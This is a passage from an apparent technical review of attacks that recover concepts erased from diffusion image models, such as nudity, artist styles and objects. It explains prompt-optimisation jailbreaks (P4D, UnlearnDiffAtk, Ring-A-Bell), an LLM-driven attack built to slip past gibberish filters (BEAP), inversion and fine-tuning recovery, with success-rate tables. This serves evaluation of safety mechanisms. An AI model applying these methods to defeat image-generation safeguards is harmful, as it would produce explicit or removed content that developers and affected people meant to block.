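| UnlearnDiffAtk | Needed | Not needed | A picture of the concept and a prompt to modify |
| Ring-A-Bell | Not needed | Not needed | A text encoder and pairs of prompts with and without the concept |

### P4D: matching the original model

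P4D starts from a prompt c, such as a request for a car, that works on the original model. The original model generates the picture, and the program adds noise to its latent. The original model then makes a noise prediction for this latent with c, and the erased model makes one with a candidate prompt c′. The search reduces the difference

‖ε*(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, c′)‖²

where the star again marks the original model. In the running example, the original model predicts 0.5 for Van Gogh's name and the ESD model predicts −0.1, so the search looks for tokens that raise the erased model's prediction to 0.5. If the two models make the same predictions from the same starting point, they should end up with similar pictures. Hsu and colleagues derive this kind of objective from the KL divergence between the two models' denoising processes, summed over all noise levels. P4D is the special case that samples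 one level at a time.

Gradients show how to adjust a vector slightly, but a token can't change by a small amount. P4D therefore keeps free vectors and replaces each with the nearest real token before it runs the model. It computes the gradient for the real tokens and applies it to the free vectors. Suppose tokens sit at 1, 2 and 4 on a line and the free vector is at 2.4, so the prompt uses the token at 2. If updates keep increasing the free vector, it passes 3 and the prompt switches to the token at 4. One variant of P4D writes a prompt from scratch, and another inserts tokens between the words of the original prompt.

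Chin and colleagues kept only the prompts for which the original model generated the concept and the protected model did not. This left 91 of 731 car prompts and 200 of 305 French horn prompts for ESD. The French horn prompts differed only in the random seed, so that test covers a single wording. For each prompt that a method produced, the team generated three images and counted a success if any showed the concept.

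| Method, tested on ESD | Car | French horn |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the prompt's words | 22.5% | 14.7% |
| Inserting random tokens | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| Learned embeddings, whole prompt | 33.7% | 25.0% |
| Learned embeddings, inserted | 41.5% | 30.1% |
| P4D, whole prompt | 40.4% | 62.6% |
| P4D, inserted tokens | 34.9% | 29.5% |
| Either P4D variant | 56.6% | 72.7% |

Their main finding is that P4D could make the safety mechanisms fail on about half of the prompts they had previously handled. This fits the variants' combined rates, which range from 41% to 73% over seven pairings of safety mechanism and concept, including Safe Latent Diffusion with nudity. Each variant alone reached between 20% and 63%. Shuffling the words, a simple baseline, brought back a car for more than a fifth of the prompts, so some of the erasure was fragile even without optimised prompts.

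Learned embeddings did much worse than real tokens on the French horn. Every sequence of real tokens is also a sequence of embeddings, so the best embeddings can't be worse than the best prompt, and the embedding search must have stopped at a poor solution. The same may have happened in some of Concept Inversion's failures.

The team also ran Textual Inversion on images from the original model and used the learned words in the protected models. On ESD, this recovered nudity for only 11.9% of the prompts. Pham's team had found that embeddings learned on erased models also worked in the original. The two results are consistent if erasure blocks the inputs that the original model most readily associates with the concept but not less typical ones.

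P4D was less effective at first against Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts, because their extra terms distort the signal that guides the search. Chin and colleagues switched those terms off during the search and back on for the test, which raised the success rate of P4D's whole-prompt variant against the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion from 25.7% to 41.0% of prompts. They call this distortion "information obfuscation" and compare it to image classifier defences that seem robust only because they hide useful gradients.

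The prompts also worked on other models, though to varying degrees. Of those that P4D found against ESD, 94.9% also worked against the strongest version of Safe Latent Diffusion, but only 17.8% of those found against that version worked against ESD. Of the prompts that beat all four safety mechanisms, 56.1% also worked on SDXL (a later version of Stable Diffusion), 30.7% on Midjourney and 8.8% on DALL·E 3. These last three rates reflect whatever filters and training data the systems have, rather than concept erasure.

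### UnlearnDiffAtk: one picture instead of a second model

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the erased model can do the original model's job in the search, because a diffusion model is also a classifier. To see which of several prompts fits a picture, add noise to the picture and check which prompt helps the model most in estimating that noise. Write L(c) for the average squared error in the noise prediction under prompt c:

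L(c) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖²

Here x is the target picture and x_t its noisy latent. If all candidate prompts are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that prompt c_i is the right label for x:

p(c_i | x) = p(x | c_i) / Σ_j p(x | c_j)

A diffusion model doesn't supply p(x | c) directly, but exp(−L(c)) is a usable stand-in for it, up to a constant factor. Substituting it and dividing top and bottom by exp(−L(c_i)) gives

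p(c_i | x) = 1 / Σ_j exp(L(c_i) − L(c_j))

so only the differences between errors matter. The attacker wants the adversarial prompt c′ to be the most probable label for a picture of the erased concept, and therefore has to minimise Σ_j exp(L(c′) − L(c_j)). This sum is awkward, since every term needs another run of the model and nobody knows which prompts belong in the list.

Zhang and colleagues remove the other prompts with Jensen's inequality. For a convex function such as exp, the value halfway between two points is at most the average of the values at those points. The difference L(c′) − L(c_j) lies halfway between 2L(c′) and −2L(c_j), so

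exp(L(c′) − L(c_j)) ≤ ½·exp(2L(c′)) + ½·exp(−2L(c_j))

The last term does not depend on c′ and exp is increasing, so it is enough to minimise L(c′), the denoising error on the target image.

The paper shows that this step loses nothing when there are two candidate labels. The same holds for any number of labels, as long as the other prompts stay fixed. Since exp(L(c′)) factors out of every term that involves another prompt, the smallest L(c′) also gives the smallest sum, and the inequality is unnecessary.

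In the one-number example, suppose the noise in a Van Gogh picture is 0.5. The erased model predicts −0.1 for his name and 0.3 for "a painting", so the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04. Used as a classifier, the model gives his name a probability of 0.42 and "a painting" 0.58. If adding tokens to his name brings the prediction to 0.48, the error falls almost to zero and the probability rises to 0.51. A real latent has 16,384 such numbers, so the differences in error add up.

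This is the same loss that Textual Inversion uses, with the search confined to real tokens. UnlearnDiffAtk adds tokens before the user's prompt, three for styles and objects and five for nudity and other unsafe content. It leaves the prompt itself unchanged, including the artist's name. The target image can come from a different model. Against ESD, images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 worked about as well as images from the version that the erased model came from.

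*Prompting4Debugging* includes a baseline with almost the same objective as UnlearnDiffAtk, but it did much worse than P4D (26.6% against 50.7% for nudity on ESD). In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, UnlearnDiffAtk slightly beat P4D in most cases. One likely reason for the difference is that the baseline searches for a complete prompt, while UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the user's prompt and searches for only a few tokens.

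For Van Gogh, the team used 50 prompts and a classifier trained on 129 painting styles. They counted a success when the classifier ranked Van Gogh first (top-1) or among the first three styles (top-3). They included top-3 because they found top-1 too strict for recognisable imitations.

| Erased model | No attack, top-1 / top-3 | P4D, top-1 / top-3 | UnlearnDiffAtk, top-1 / top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
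| ESD | 2% / 16% | 30% / 78% | 32% / 76% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10% / 32% | 54% / 90% | 56% / 90% |
| Concept ablation | 12% / 52% | 68% / 94% | 77% / 92% |
| UCE | 62% / 78% | 98% / 100% | 94% / 100% |

With 50 prompts, every rate should be a multiple of 2%, so the 77% is probably an error. UCE had hardly removed the style before the attack, so its high rates under attack are weak evidence of recovery. ESD resisted the attack best on the top-1 measure, but Van Gogh was still among the classifier's top three guesses in three-quarters of cases.

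In *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the original, unerased model scored 76% top-1 with ordinary Van Gogh prompts and 96% under UnlearnDiffAtk. The added tokens therefore strengthen the style even when nothing has been erased, which may also explain some of the gain on erased models.

For objects, GPT-4 wrote 50 prompts per class, and the team checked that the original model could draw the object from them.

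| Object erased with ESD | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Tench | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% |

Concept Inversion, which learns embeddings, recovered more of each object from ESD than the searched tokens did. Both methods did best on churches and parachutes, so ESD removed these objects less thoroughly than the others.

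The two papers' results for Forget-Me-Not conflict. Concept Inversion recovered no churches from Pham's version, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk recovered them for 96% of prompts from Zhang and colleagues' version, which still drew a church for 52% of prompts without any attack. The two teams evidently produced very different models with the same method, which supports the suspicion that Pham's training settings caused the damage.

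The nudity test used 142 prompts from I2P. ESD failed on 20.42% of them without an attack, 69.71% under P4D and 76.05% under UnlearnDiffAtk. The no-attack figure comes from a supplementary table but is now a standard reference, and *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it in its baseline for ESD. Xiang and colleagues measured far lower rates with a stricter judge of nudity.

The same supplementary table includes an attack with random tokens, which had as many tries as UnlearnDiffAtk had optimisation steps and succeeded on 57.75% of the prompts. Changing the prompt repeatedly, without any guidance from the model, thus accounts for two-thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's rise from the no-attack rate of 20% to 76%. The optimisation itself therefore contributed less than that rise suggests. The random attack is also stronger evidence that the erasure is weak than the headline result, because it needs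 neither the weights nor any expertise.

The optimisation is also slow. On one workstation graphics card, UnlearnDiffAtk took an average of 26 minutes per prompt for unsafe content, 31 for objects and 39 for Van Gogh, compared with 35, 44 and 51 for P4D. At that rate, UnlearnDiffAtk would take about 32 hours for the 50 Van Gogh prompts. Each result applies to only one prompt, whereas a word learned by Concept Inversion works in any sentence.

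### Ring-A-Bell: searching without the erased model

Ring-A-Bell relies on the fact that the best-known erasure methods leave the text encoder alone. The attacker writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh" and "a harbour". Writing f for the text encoder, the difference between the embeddings in each pair, averaged over N pairs, gives a direction for the concept:

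ĉ = (1/N) · Σ [f(prompt with the concept) − f(prompt without it)]

The attack then adds this direction to the embedding of an ordinary prompt c, scaled by a strength η, and looks for real tokens c′ whose embedding comes closest to the result:

minimise ‖f(c′) − (f(c) + η·ĉ)‖²

In a toy example with two-number embeddings, the harbour pair differs by (0.2, 0.4) and a portrait pair by (0.2, 0.6), so the direction is their average, (0.2, 0.5). If "a wheat field" has the embedding (0.5, 0.2) and the strength is 2, the target is (0.9, 1.2). A genetic algorithm then recombines and randomly alters a population of candidate prompts, favouring those whose embeddings are nearest the target. The search never runs an image model, so the attacker can prepare prompts offline and then try them on any system.

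Hsu and colleagues tested nudity and violence but no styles or objects. The table gives the share of 95 nudity prompts that produced flagged images. The last column uses the best of three settings for each prompt.

| Model | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Best of three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% |
| ESD | 12.6% | 35.8% | 55.8% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.9% | 68.4% | 94.7% |
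| Concept ablation | 59.0% | 89.5% | 96.8% |
| Negative prompt | 4.2% | 34.7% | 49.5% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strongest) | 2.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% |

QF-Attack, an earlier method that also needs only the text encoder, reached 6.3% on ESD, lower than the rate for the unmodified prompts. Ring-A-Bell's gain on ESD is real but overstates the recovery, because the attack also raised the original model's rate by 41 points. It makes prompts more explicit in general, which raises the rate on erased models too. Concept ablation had not reduced nudity, as the authors acknowledge, so its row is not evidence of recovery.

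Hsu and colleagues also ran the attack with Stable Diffusion's safety filter switched on, which lowered Ring-A-Bell's success rate on ESD from 35.8% to 9.5%. For violence, the rate fell only from 54.0% to 49.2%.

### Readable prompts from a language model

A service can filter out prompts made of unrelated fragments by running a small language model over incoming text and rejecting whatever looks like gibberish. BEAP, the attack that Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Erased but Exploitable*, avoids this filter by having a large language model write the prompts. The attacker knows which concept was erased and can submit prompts and look at the images, but has no access to the weights or the service's text encoder.

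The language model paraphrases a starting prompt in several ways, and the erased model generates images from the paraphrases. Three automatic judges score the images on whether the concept appears, how well they match the starting prompt, and their quality. The language model uses these scores to write the next batch of prompts, and this repeats for up to 100 images per starting prompt. The language model also receives a list of everyday English words close to the concept's direction. BEAP computes this direction much as Ring-A-Bell does, but with a separate, publicly available encoder.

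Komaei Koma and colleagues tested five erasure methods on the 200 I2P prompts that most often lead to nudity, and scored the results with a detector that the search had not used. BEAP succeeded on 97.8% of prompts on average, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk, which had full access to the weights. BEAP needed an average of 32 images per prompt, counting failed searches as the full 100. Success rates were generally still high without the word list, so the paraphrasing probably accounts for most of BEAP's success.

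When the team also required the picture to be good and to fit the starting prompt, Ring-A-Bell's success fell to zero for all five methods. That criterion favours BEAP, which optimises the same scores, and the team presents these figures as a diagnostic rather than an independent test.

BEAP's result is the closest of these to ordinary use, since a persistent person could find such prompts by hand. It is less clear what the result shows about whether the model has kept the erased concept. A readable prompt can describe a golf ball without naming it, as "a small white ball covered in dimples", and the model can then assemble the object from parts that nobody tried to erase. A three-token prefix leaves far less room for such a description.

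Recovery also depends on whether the attacker searches for prompts against the particular model under test. In *M-ErasureBench*, adversarial prompts raised the rate at which ESD reproduced erased concepts from 26.5% to 66.7%, and UCE's from 18.5% to 36.9%. Receler, an erasure method trained against such prompts, stayed at about 15%. BEAP averaged 97.8% over five erasure methods, including Receler, so its rate on Receler must have been at least 89%. The two studies used different concepts and judges, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a method that withstands existing prompts may still fail when someone searches for new ones.

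All of BEAP's tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. The older searches do badly on Flux, a newer family of image generators with a different design. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to Flux's text encoder, T5, whose embeddings depend heavily on the whole sentence, whereas CLIP's reflect individual words. When they computed Ring-A-Bell's direction for nudity with each encoder, the nearest words in CLIP's vocabulary were synonyms, while the nearest in T5's were unrelated, such as "matter" and "according". The direction that guides Ring-A-Bell's search is therefore of little use in Flux.

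On Flux, gradient searches like P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk have to work with T5 prompt embeddings, which can have nearly 18 times as many numbers as CLIP ones. Jiang and colleagues report that optimising one prompt can take more than 20 minutes. This is a weak explanation for the searches' failures, because UnlearnDiffAtk took longer than that on Stable Diffusion and still succeeded. The failures also don't show that erasure works better on Flux, because the same team restored the erased concepts by fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights.

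## Tests that need no prompt search

A concept may remain in a model even when a search for prompts or embeddings fails to recover it. To avoid relying on such a search, researchers can keep an ordinary prompt and change another part of the generation process, such as the partly denoised image, the noise, or the network's internal values.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ran several such tests on seven erasure methods in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). Co-authors Rohit Gandikota and David Bau had worked on ESD, and three others, including Minh Pham, had worked on Concept Inversion.

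### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues describe two ways in which erasure could stop a model from drawing churches. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw churches, but the word "church" no longer guides it to them. In destruction-based removal, the word still guides the image in the same direction as before, but the model has become unlikely to draw churches whatever the prompt. In the notation of the Concept Inversion study, avoidance lowers P(x|y) for the concept's name, and destruction lowers P(x).

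These two models of erasure predict different behaviour when something other than the prompt puts the erased concept in the picture. In the one-number example, ESD reversed the shift caused by Van Gogh's name but left the unconditional prediction at 0.2. If a noisy latent already shows the beginnings of a Van Gogh, that unconditional prediction should continue the painting. Destruction would change the 0.2 itself, so the model would spoil the painting.

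The team tested ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, and two later methods designed to resist recovery, RECE and STEREO. It also tested two cruder methods. Gradient ascent, which Kumari and colleagues had tried before, trains the model to increase its loss on pictures of the concept. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.1, an edit of strength 2 lowers the original weight from 1.0 to 0.8.

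Lu and colleagues erased ten objects, nearly all from the Imagenette test, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol, one concept at a time. They used a ResNet-50 classifier to evaluate the objects and CLIP scores to evaluate both objects and styles. The table gives the share of images in which the classifier found the erased object. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that the edit should not have affected.

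| Method | Concept named | Textual Inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Inpainting | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 69.1% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 69.1% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 68.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 68.5% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
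| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 63.8% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 66.8% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 61.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt simply names the concept. But Textual Inversion, the procedure behind Concept Inversion, recovered the object in at least 31.8% of images from UCE, ESD-x, RECE and ESD-u, and in at most 6.3% from the other three. Those three also harmed unrelated concepts the most, and ranking all seven methods by this harm gives almost the same order as ranking them by resistance to Textual Inversion.

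How robust RECE appears depends heavily on the test. A learned word brought the object back in 58.2% of images, while UnlearnDiffAtk did so in only 7.2%, so someone who ran only UnlearnDiffAtk might call the method robust.

### Finishing a picture that the erased model did not start

For the inpainting test, the original model drew the concept, the team covered a square in the middle of the picture, and the erased model filled it in. Users could do the same on any website that lets them upload a photo and repaint part of it. The classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the repaired pictures for every erasure method, compared with 77.7% for the original model. But the square covered only a fifth of the picture, so the classifier could probably recognise an object such as a garbage truck from the rest.

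The team's CLIP scores are a better guide because they cover only the repainted square. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, ESD-x 26.8, Task Vector 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and ESD-u 23.9. *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier workshop paper by the same team, reported that destruction methods inpaint much worse than avoidance methods and suggested that ESD-u works by avoidance. Here ESD-u scored lower than gradient ascent and Task Vector, the two methods that paper classed as destructive, so inpainting does not separate the groups cleanly.

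In the completion test, the erased model takes over much earlier. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the erased model runs the rest. After 5 steps the latent is still mostly noise, with little more than a rough layout. UCE still turned 42.7% of these latents into images of the erased object, about ten times its rate when it ran all 50 steps. In this experiment UCE had replaced each concept's name with the empty prompt, so the name should no longer have steered the image. In the one-number example, guidance would give 0.2 + 7.5 × 0 = 0.2. UCE probably finished a church, for example, because its unconditional prediction still leads towards one when the layout suggests it.

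A high completion rate could also mean that the model is good at finishing pictures in general. The results for gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO help to rule this out. Models erased with these methods received the same kind of 5-step sketches and completed at most 3.2% of them, so the sketches alone do not determine the object. General damage to the models can't explain these low rates, since the gradient-ascent models still drew unrelated concepts recognisably 52.2% of the time.

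That comparison still overstates what UCE had kept. Gradient ascent trains a model to make bad predictions for pictures of churches, so the model may ruin a sketch that one with no knowledge of churches could have finished as a building with a tower. The right control would be a model trained only on pictures without churches and given the same sketches. Without that control, the 5-step results are better evidence of stored knowledge than the 10-step results, because the original model contributed less to the 5-step images. STEREO's rise from 3.2% to 21.2% probably comes more from the extra information in the longer sketch than from anything STEREO had failed to erase.

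### Extra noise and classifier guidance

An image generator can add a little fresh noise after each denoising step. Without it, the same prompt and starting noise always give the same picture. Lu and colleagues added more fresh noise than usual and kept the original prompt. If erasure only steers the process away from churches, the extra noise may move it back to a point from which the model can still draw one.

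Without fresh noise, the erased models produced the concept close to 0% of the time. With the usual amount of noise, the classifier found it in 13.8% of images for ESD-u, 20.6% for ESD-x and 18.3% for UCE. Extra noise raised these rates to 27.7%, 30.7% and 21.9%. For UCE, most of the increase came from the usual noise, and the extra noise added only 3.6 percentage points.

The probe also made 24 images per prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. If each image had an independent 2% chance of showing a church and CLIP always picked a church when there was one, the chosen image would show a church 38% of the time. Choosing among many images can account for some of the gain, as random retries did in the UnlearnDiffAtk study.

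The team sketches a proof that the probe can recover an erased concept. They assume that some latents still carry a weak signal of the concept, and conclude that with added noise the probability of drawing it is above zero. But Gaussian noise gives almost any picture some tiny probability, even in a model that has lost the concept completely. The argument therefore doesn't distinguish avoidance from destruction, so the evidence for either has to come from the measured rates.

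The extra noise recovered churches from UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u in cases where Textual Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk failed. Textual Inversion's failure is surprising, since Pham's team had recovered churches from ESD in most images with nearly the same attack. It may come from how the learned word was fitted, a doubt that a test without optimisation avoids.

Classifier guidance steers the picture more directly, using a small classifier trained on noisy latents to estimate the probability p that a latent contains the concept. At each denoising step, the program computes how the classifier's loss, −log p, changes with each number in the latent (the gradient) and shifts the latent to reduce the loss. The erased model then continues from the shifted latent. Suppose a latent is a single number x and p = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 0, p is 0.5 and the gradient is −1, so a step of 0.1 against the gradient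 moves x to 0.1 and p to about 0.55.

Lu and colleagues report that classifier guidance brought out traces of the concept even in models that had withstood the other tests. This is weaker evidence than completion provides, because at every step the classifier adds outside information about what the concept looks like. Enough guidance might push even a model that had never learned the concept towards pictures that the classifier labels as showing it.

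### What the model draws instead

In their last test, Lu and colleagues prompted each model with the concept's name at successive strengths of erasure and looked at how the pictures changed. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, Van Gogh's style decayed gradually and gave way to a similar style. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the change was more abrupt, and the replacement pictures varied widely.

This fits the two models. If the name still leads to a region where the model can no longer draw well, the process should end at the nearest thing it can draw, which the workshop paper calls a "memory sink". If the name no longer guides the process, the results should resemble the diverse pictures the model draws with no prompt. The team measured this by generating 25 images per concept from each model, then comparing how far their average CLIP embedding had moved and how widely the embeddings spread.

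The researchers also checked whether the erasure had created the memory sinks. They learned an embedding for the replacement pictures in the original model and generated 100 images with it. These images showed the replacement concept about as consistently as the erased model's images did, so the erasure had redirected the erased concept's name to something the original model could already generate.

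Lu and colleagues conclude that most erasure techniques work by avoidance. The results support this conclusion for UCE, ESD-x and RECE, but less clearly for ESD-u, which resisted Textual Inversion better and inpainted poorly. They accept that the division is not absolute, and name Task Vector, STEREO and MACE as methods whose results with visual context don't match their resistance to optimised attacks. Avoidance and destruction are better seen as two ends of a scale.

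### Starting noise that yields erased images

Stable Diffusion starts every image from a grid of 16,384 random numbers, the starting noise. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025), Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues asked whether some starting noise still leads an erased model to produce pictures of the erased concept. They reasoned that if the model had forgotten churches, no likely starting noise should give a good picture of one.

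They look for this noise by running the generation process backwards, which is called diffusion inversion. The program encodes a photograph of a church as a latent and uses the erased model's noise predictions to work back, step by step, to the starting noise that should produce the photograph. It then generates an image from that noise, with the photograph's caption as the prompt, and compares the two.

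They score the match with PSNR, a measure of pixel error on which higher is better. At 25 dB, the typical error is about 14 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. To score how likely the starting noise is, they use its negative log-likelihood under the normal distribution that supplies random noise:

NLL(z) = ½ · Σ zᵢ² + (16,384 / 2) · ln 2π

For random noise this score is about 23,200, with a standard deviation of about 90, and a higher score means less likely noise. The test computes the score for pictures of the erased concept and for a reference set of COCO photographs without the concept. The final measure, the relative distance, is the distance of the erased-concept pictures from random noise divided by the distance of the reference photographs from random noise. A value near 1 means that the erased concept is no harder to reach than an ordinary photograph.

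The team tested nine erasure methods on up to six concepts each, including Van Gogh, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench. Average PSNR was generally 25 dB or more. The largest relative distance was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes, and many erased models scored about the same as the original.

ESD's best score of 2.49 is more modest than it looks, because the measure evidently compares squared distances from random noise. The paper illustrates such a score with average NLLs of 25,900 for the erased pictures and 24,900 for the reference pictures. These are 2,700 and 1,700 away from random noise, a ratio of about 1.6, and the square of that ratio is about 2.5.

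"Likely" is relative here. In the same illustration, the reference photographs lie about 19 standard deviations from random noise, so a user who drew starting noise at random would in practice never get the noise for a particular photograph, whether or not it showed a church. Rusanovsky and colleagues found that the noise for erased pictures is about as unusual as the noise for ordinary ones. They do not present the method as an attack, and it would be a poor one because it requires the finished picture as input.

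They also found many different starting noises for the same picture. They began with an unrelated image, adjusted its latent until the autoencoder decoded it as the target picture, and then inverted that latent. On an ESD model with Van Gogh erased, a set of these noises reproduced one picture with an average PSNR of 24.66 dB. They therefore suggest that fully erasing a concept may be intractable. But some of the variety probably comes from the autoencoder, which ESD does not change and which can decode different latents into nearly the same picture. The starting noise also has as many numbers as the latent, so it may carry most of the picture, and the test's value depends on whether inversion can reproduce arbitrary images.

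In *M-ErasureBench*, inversion with an empty prompt or just the word "image" reproduced the erased concept more than half the time in nearly all categories. Only one erasure method, TARGET, kept the rate below 50% in a few categories, such as deer and horses. Even without access to the erased model's weights, the rate with an empty prompt exceeded 50% in most categories.

*TINA* also inverts images with an empty prompt, and optimises the inversion to make it more accurate. This test is more informative for methods such as ESD-u, which change the layers that process the image, than for UCE and ESD-x, which change only the layers that take in the text. If an edit to those text layers doesn't change the model's response to the empty prompt, a test without text in effect runs on the original model, and recovering the concept shows only that the edit affected how the model responds to text.

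### LURE

In *LURE* (2026), Sun, Yang and colleagues try to explain all these routes together. They treat the match between a prompt and a picture as a function of the text, the model's weights and the latent, and argue that changing any one of them can bring an erased concept back. Learned embeddings and searched prompts change the text, and inversion changes the latent.

Sun and colleagues base their argument on the implicit function theorem. If a smooth function ties the weights and the best latent together, a small change in the weights changes the latent predictably, and they give a formula for the change that would restore the original match. The formula requires certain matrices of second derivatives to be invertible. They derive this from the assumption that the network is smooth, but smoothness does not guarantee it. In a network with hundreds of millions of weights, many changes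 to the weights barely affect the output, which is the situation in which no inverse exists. The theory is therefore better read as motivation for the method than as proof that recovery always works.

Unlike the other tests here, LURE also changes the weights. It trains the erased model on a few example pictures with the concept's name as the prompt, using the ordinary diffusion loss. It can restore several concepts at once, but all concepts share the same matrices, so an update that restores churches may disturb tench. To limit this, Sun and colleagues add a loss that pushes the noise predictions for different concepts towards being orthogonal. This loss partly conflicts with the diffusion loss, which trains all predictions for the same noisy latent to estimate the same noise. During generation, a further check keeps the picture close to the target concept.

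The LURE team reports recovering several concepts at once, with high quality, from models edited with UCE, RECE and SPEED. LURE trains on new pictures, so it is a fine-tuning attack, and its success doesn't show that the erased models had kept the concepts.

### Probing inside the network

The tests so far judge a model by its images. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, instead intervene on its activations, the numbers that pass between layers during generation. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They train it only on the original model's activations, then use it to analyze the activations of both the original and the erased model.

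To find the features for a concept, the method runs pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene, and records how much each feature's value changes. Features score highest when they respond strongly and consistently to "cat" in the original model but weakly in the erased one. For example, if a feature's average difference is 4 in the original model, with a standard deviation of 2, and 1 in the erased model, its specificity is 4/2 = 2 and its persistence is 1/4. Its score is then 2 × (1 − 1/4) = 1.5. A feature that kept its full response would score 0.

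The audit then generates a picture with the erased model and the ordinary prompt. At every step, it adds the original model's difference (4), multiplied by an adjustable strength, to each selected feature. It uses the same few dozen additions for all prompts and seeds, and tests them on scenes that the search did not use. As a control, the team adds the same values to randomly chosen features. The table gives the share of test images in which a detector found the concept, for four of the six erasure methods.

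| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Truck | 100% | 96% | 79% | 62% | 34% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% | 18% | 92% | 56% |
| Van Gogh | 68% | 12% | 0% | 15% | Not tested |
| Monet | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat | 84% | 94% | 55% | 78% | 91% |
| Kirchner | 89% | 5% | 0% | 6% | 6% |

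The random features almost never worked. They reached at most 14% across all the methods and concepts, apart from one bicycle test at 44%, so the choice of features matters. These results are somewhat optimistic because the team ran each test with two ways of choosing the layers and reported whichever did better on the test images.

ESD-x and UCE change only the cross-attention layers, so the rest of the network can still turn the original model's activations into a cat. ESD-u changes those other layers, and recovery from it was much lower for cats and fire hydrants. Lu and colleagues found the same contrast with Textual Inversion, which recovered the object half as often from ESD-u as from ESD-x.

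The low figures for most styles do not show that those styles are gone. Pham's team recovered Van Gogh from ESD and UCE well enough to convince human raters. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a failure applies only to the features and strength they tried. A successful injection may also supply part of the concept instead of reactivating it, because the features and the added values come from the original model. Some pictures that passed the detector showed only the concept's textures or parts.

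### Finding out what was erased

All these tests require the tester to know which concept to look for. A company that releases an erased model may not say what it removed, for instance if it erased the likenesses of people who had asked for privacy. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) describes TRACER, a program that identifies the erased concepts from the weights. The attacker needs the public original weights W, the released weights W′ and a list of candidate words, but does not need to know the erasure method or the number of erased concepts.

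For each weight matrix that the edit changed, TRACER subtracts the original weights from the edited ones to get ΔW = W′ − W. It then computes ΔWᵀΔW, which shows the input directions the edit responds to and how strongly. It combines these matrices across layers and looks for words whose vectors account for the change.

For example, the toy UCE edit from earlier changed the matrix from (4, 1) to (1, 1), so ΔW = (−3, 0) and the total strength of the edit is 9. The erased word (1, 0) accounts for all 9, and the replacement word (0, 1) for none. The neighbour (0.8, 0.6) accounts for 0.64 × 9 = 5.76, or 64%. The erased word stands out even though the edit also shifted its neighbour.

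Real word vectors overlap much more than those in the toy example, since many share a few strong components that would make them all look like erased concepts. TRACER therefore scales those components down before it scores the words. To handle several erased concepts, it picks the best-scoring word, removes the part of the change that this word explains, and repeats. It stops when no remaining candidate's score stands out from the rest, and the number of words picked is its estimate of how many concepts the publisher erased. In the toy example, none of the change remains after the first word, so the count is one.

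The procedure takes seconds and generates no images. Deng and colleagues report that on image models it was 150 to 137,000 times faster and considerably more accurate than the alternatives, such as generating images of every candidate with both models and comparing them. It also worked on video models.

Someone with the original weights can use the attack to learn which people or styles the publisher chose to remove, information the original weights do not contain. The attack compares the original weights with the edited ones, so a publisher that withholds either set is not exposed to it.

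## Recovery by fine-tuning the erased model

People who download an open image model often train it further, for instance to draw their own products or match a house style of illustration. If this training undoes an earlier developer's erasure, they can recover the erased concept without intending to.

Kumari and colleagues conceded that fine-tuning could undo their method, and Pham's team left fine-tuning out of their study, reasoning that enough pictures would bring back any concept. This assumes the pictures show the concept. If fine-tuning on pictures of something else brings the concept back, those pictures can't have taught it to the model, so the model must have kept it through the erasure.

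### Concepts that return after training on other things

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call this effect concept resurgence. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned each erased model on pictures that excluded the erased concepts. Besides ESD, UCE, MACE and Scissorhands, they used three methods:

- SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt.
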